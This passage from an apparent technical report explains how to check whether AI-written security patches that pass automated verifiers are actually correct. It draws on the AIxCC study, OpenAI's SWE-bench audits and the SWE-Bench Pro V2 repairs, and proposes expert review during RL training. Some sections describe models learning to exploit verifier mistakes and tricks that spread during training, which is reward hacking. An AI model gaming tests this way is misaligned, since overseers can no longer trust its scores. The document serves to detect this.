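Running a patch can show that it behaves differently from the reference patch, but not which of the two is right. The controls and attacks in the previous section have the same limit, because they assume the reference patch and the task statement are correct. Someone who understands the program has to check both.

### Questions for an expert

| Question | Example from the record parser | Error if nobody asks |
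|---|---|---|
| Is the root cause gone? | A patch stops every known crashing file, but another function copies names with the same missing check | False accept |
| Is the reference patch right? | The maintainers' fix refuses names over 32 bytes but allows truncated files | False accept |
| Is a rejected patch a valid alternative? | A patch safely shortens an oversized name instead of returning −1 | False reject |
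| Does the task statement match the tests? | The tests require −1, but the task only asks for a safe parser | False reject |

Generating more inputs doesn't necessarily expose a wrong reference patch. If the maintainers' fix didn't handle truncated files, those files would crash both the vulnerable and the patched program. PatchBench's sorting rule keeps only inputs that crash just the vulnerable program or crash neither. A verifier with the same rule would drop the truncated files, so any patch with the same omission would pass.

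### Patches from the AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested the seven finalist teams on 63 vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects. Security experts wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old bugs, so that language models couldn't recall a published fix. A few were real, previously unknown bugs discovered while the organisers were preparing the contest.

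In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same vulnerabilities to two patching agents. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from the winning team, Team Atlanta. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability and could write up to three patches per run. A patch had to build, stop the PoC and pass the functional tests. Two experts then judged whether the patches that passed were correct, which took about one person-week per agent.

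The experts found errors in 20 of the 53 Claude Code results (37.7%) and 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval results (45.6%) that had passed the automatic checks. These seem to be counts of vulnerabilities, not individual patches, since the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of vulnerabilities each agent fixed. If one good patch in three runs was enough to count as a fix, the share of wrong patches could be higher than these percentages.

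| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | In the PDF library pdfbox, a fixed limit on the number of iterations instead of a fix for the infinite loop |
| Incomplete fix | In the Mongoose web server, a change to the files in the sanitizer report but not to the combined source file that the report left out |
| Changed behaviour | In the image library libavif, wrong colours at the edges |
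| New bug | In systemd, a memory leak after the patch removed a call that frees memory |
| Missing domain knowledge | In Wireshark, confusion between the length a packet claims and a length the program has verified |

Better automatic checks could have caught some of these. A leak detector would report the memory leak, and comparing outputs would reveal the wrong colours if a test image triggered them. The iteration limit is harder to catch, because a test would need a valid document long enough to reach it.

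Shen and colleagues cite this study as showing that 16% to 38% of patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were wrong despite passing automatic validation. The 38% is Claude Code's result in the laboratory experiment, but the 16% appears to come from Team Atlanta's 83.8% patch accuracy in the contest, which covers only the patches its system submitted after its own filtering. The range therefore doesn't show that Team Atlanta's agents wrote wrong patches less than half as often as Claude Code did. Many of the study's researchers also belonged to Team Atlanta, although the contest's organisers supplied the data.

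### Correcting the reference patches

For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues inspected the reference patch for every task to see whether it fixed the root cause. They discarded the task if the maintainers' change had nothing to do with the root cause. More often, the fix was sound but the same commit contained unrelated changes, which they removed. Those changes could have caused false rejects, because a correct patch would produce different output from the reference wherever an unrelated change affected the output.

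The manual review found about 9 of 126 accepted Codex patches (7.1%) incomplete, which is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 13%. These patches changed more of the surrounding program than they needed to.

### OpenAI's audits of test suites

Reviews of ordinary coding benchmarks have involved more people, and they show how many errors a careful review can miss. In 2024, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of the three saw a severe problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

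In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of those 500 tasks, which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team checked every problem they reported. The engineers found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

Most of these problems would cause false rejects. In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

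The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. Epoch AI estimated the overall rate at roughly 5% to 10% and noted that the figure depends on how strictly reviewers judge and how much they rely on a project's conventions. Careful reviewers can therefore disagree about what a programmer should be able to infer from the task.

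Overly strict tests can also reward memorisation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. In RL, a test like this would reward rollouts that recall the published fix and fail those that solve the problem as described.

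OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but later withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two parallel reviews of 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, all flagged by an automated filter. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own judgment before they could see the filter's analysis, and found 249.

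The engineers named overly weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A designer who relied only on agents might therefore miss many of the defects that cause false accepts. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort that repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The often-quoted 404 engineer-hours were spent judging flags on 200 tasks, about two hours each. A final review then edited another 340 tasks, mostly by changing the files that control grading.

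Two audits produced the 200 flagged tasks. In the first, an AI agent compared the instructions, tests and reference patch without running anything, and a person checked its flags. In the second, a language model examined failed attempts by strong coding agents and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. The second audit found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some defects appear only when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

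Twenty-three engineers then decided whether each flag was correct, citing the relevant line of a file. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. High-priority flags got a second independent review and a third by the project team. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, the engineers added that behaviour to the instructions without explaining how the reference patch implemented it.

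One task required a list of installed macOS applications. Agents reported one program as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` extension. Once the instructions included this requirement, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

To check a repaired instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that the instruction is sufficient, but not that the tests reject wrong patches. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for only one. Rajan later found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

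### A procedure for reviewing patches during training

Different projects have used most of the steps below on benchmarks or collections of patches. The suggestion to combine them to monitor a security training run is our inference from that work.

| Step | Documented use | Suggested use in security training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | OpenAI's five engineers per task | Two experts per patch |
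| Measured agreement | Rajan's kappas between model reviewers | Kappa between the experts |
| Adjudication | SWE-Bench Pro V2's further reviews | A third expert settles disputes |
| Fixed set of labelled patches | Stored good solutions in attacker-fixer loops | Correct and wrong patches, rerun after every verifier change |
| Numbered versions | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A version number stored with every reward |
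| Rescoring | Second grades in a clean container for SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Saved patches from earlier checkpoints, graded again |

The experts should work without seeing the verifier's verdict, each other's labels or which checkpoint produced the patch. Each batch should mix accepted and rejected patches, or the experts could guess the verdict. Each label needs evidence, such as an input that still causes an overflow or the line where a check is missing. If the evidence is an input, the designer can run it and often turn it into a new test.

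Raw agreement between experts can look better than it is when most patches are correct. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two experts review 100 patches. Both call 85 correct and 5 wrong, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90%, but two people who each called 10% of patches wrong at random would agree on 82% on average, so kappa is only 0.44. The experts agree on only 5 of the 15 patches that at least one of them considers wrong.

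Disagreement can also change the estimated error rate. When Rajan examined 873 patches from a training set, two model reviewers agreed that 56 (6.4%) were wrong, while at least one of them considered 92 (10.5%) wrong.

A third expert can settle a factual dispute, such as whether an attacker can still reach the faulty copy. If the experts disagree about what the program is supposed to do, a majority vote won't help much. The designer should instead clarify the task statement or allow both behaviours.

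The designer can then run every new version of the verifier on the labelled patches. A version that rejects a known correct patch or accepts a known wrong one needs fixing before training continues. The designer should keep some of the labelled patches hidden from whoever edits the verifier, to check that the edits also work on patches the editor hasn't seen.

The labels will need corrections. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) started with 90 Django patches that a strengthened test suite had labelled, 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. Each patch gave the same test results in all three runs. Language-model agents then applied a set of labelling rules, the three authors each checked 30 patches, and the first author made the final decisions. Eight of the "wrong" patches turned out to be correct, and most of these had failed because a test required a detail that the issue didn't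 specify. Three of the "correct" patches failed on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

Terminal-Bench shows how versioning can work. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit in which each suspected defect comes with evidence and a proposed repair, and the maintainers decide which repairs to accept. It reports that the accepted repairs became version 2.1, and warns that tasks using live online services can change in difficulty after the audit.

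Verifier version numbers matter in training because a stricter verifier can make an improving model look worse, or hide a real decline. A designer who tightens the verifier between two checkpoints can grade the saved patches from both checkpoints with both versions to see how much of the score change came from the verifier.

| Model | Old verifier | New verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 60% pass | 50% pass |
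| Step 200 | 70% pass | 48% pass |

The recorded score fell by 12 points, from 60% under the old verifier to 48% under the better one. When both versions of the model are scored by the same verifier, the score falls by only 2 points under the better verifier and rises by 10 under the old one. The model may therefore have been learning to exploit the old verifier's mistakes. Rescoring can't undo that training, so the designer might have to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

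### How many patches to review

If a share *p* of rewarded patches is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit on the error rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no errors in 100 patches is still compatible with an error rate as high as about 3%. If each training step rewards 500 patches, about 15 of them could be wrong. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 patches with no errors. If the experts find 7 errors in 100 patches, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 14%.

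These calculations assume that the patches are independent, but rollouts on the same task often share a mistake. If the 100 patches came from ten tasks, and the patches for each task were all right or all wrong, the upper limit would be about 26% instead of 3%. It is safer to sample many tasks and review one patch from each, weighting each task by its number of rewarded rollouts.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate but finds few errors when errors are rare. Experts can find more by looking at cases where the tests disagree with an auxiliary signal, for instance where a patch passes but an LLM judge thinks it leaves the root cause in place. These cases are unrepresentative, so the designer has to weight the results. Suppose the verifier has rewarded 10,000 patches:

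| Group | Patches | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated wrong patches in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals disagree | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Signals agree | 9,500 | 100 | 3 | 285 |

The estimated error rate is 485 in 10,000, or 4.9%. Simply pooling the 200 reviewed patches would give 21.5%. More than half of the estimated errors are in the group where every signal agreed, so reviewing only disagreements would miss most of them.

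Estimating false rejects requires a separate sample of failed attempts. Most failures, such as patches that don't compile, will be uninteresting, so reviewers can focus on patches that stop every PoC variant but fail a developer's test or output comparison. SWE-Bench Pro V2 documents an audit of failed attempts. False rejects can effectively remove whole tasks from training. Before the repairs, every agent configuration had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions later changed.

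### Why one review isn't enough

Experts reviewing a verifier see only the patches the model was writing when they took their sample. Training then makes the kinds of patches the verifier accepts more common, including incorrect ones. Suppose 1% of rewarded patches use a trick that the verifier misses. A random sample of 100 rewarded patches has a 37% chance of containing none that use it. If training doubles the odds of the trick every ten steps, its share of rewarded patches will reach about 24% after 50 steps, with no change to the verifier.

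The doubling rate is invented, and errors don't always spread, as Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises showed. The only way to know whether they have spread is to measure again what share is wrong.

The expert reviews described here covered fixed sets of tasks or patches, and none followed one model through training. *One to More, More to One* (2026) compares checkpoints on the same 618 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which were left after an audit, using a fixed evaluation setup. This makes the model's scores comparable, but it doesn't measure whether the tests misjudge patches from later checkpoints more often. Xiaomi comes closer by using a language model to audit attempts during training, but it publishes no expert-checked error rate over time.

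A designer could have experts review a new random sample of rewarded patches at regular intervals to estimate the share that are wrong. A jump in the pass rate, a change in the typical patch or a new version of the verifier would be a good reason to review a sample early. The experts should also relabel a few patches from earlier samples without knowing which ones they are. Otherwise, a rise in the error rate might only mean that the experts have become stricter.

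Small samples will reveal only large changes. The experts would need to review about 430 patches at each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. With a sample of 100, they could still find a new exploit or detect a rise from 5% to 25%. When experts find a repeated pattern, the designer can search all the saved patches for it, which is likely to be more useful than waiting for a statistically clear trend.

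### Cost and automation

The AIxCC review took roughly 45 minutes per vulnerability, assuming a 40-hour week, and the engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 took about two hours per flagged task. At those rates, reviewing 100 patches would take 75 to 200 hours. Doing so at each of ten checkpoints would cost $75,000 to $200,000, assuming $100 an hour. That is expensive for a small laboratory, but less than the roughly $330,000 spent on language-model grading in Xiaomi's largest run.

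Experts can spend more of their time on difficult cases if software handles the simple ones. Nobody needs to read a patch if the patched program still crashes on a PoC variant. Agents can also build the program, trace the faulty value and propose an input that would prove a patch wrong. An expert can then run the input and decide whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

Using agents to choose what people review saves the most time but carries more risk. The engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 rejected the agents' flags on 45 of 200 tasks, but checking the flags took a manageable amount of work. Errors that agents don't flag are more serious because nobody looks for them. OpenAI's agent review reported weak tests less than half as often as its engineers did. People should therefore review the random sample even when every automatic check agrees, and they should record their own verdict before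 reading an agent's analysis.

Reviewers also need to know the software. An expert in memory safety might approve a Wireshark patch that misreads a network protocol, as the agents did. For a project with unusual rules, one reviewer could be a security specialist and the other someone who has worked on that code. Maintainers have little time, so it makes sense to save it for disputes about intended behaviour and for reference patches. Reference patches merit this attention because one wrong patch can affect the reward of every rollout on its task.
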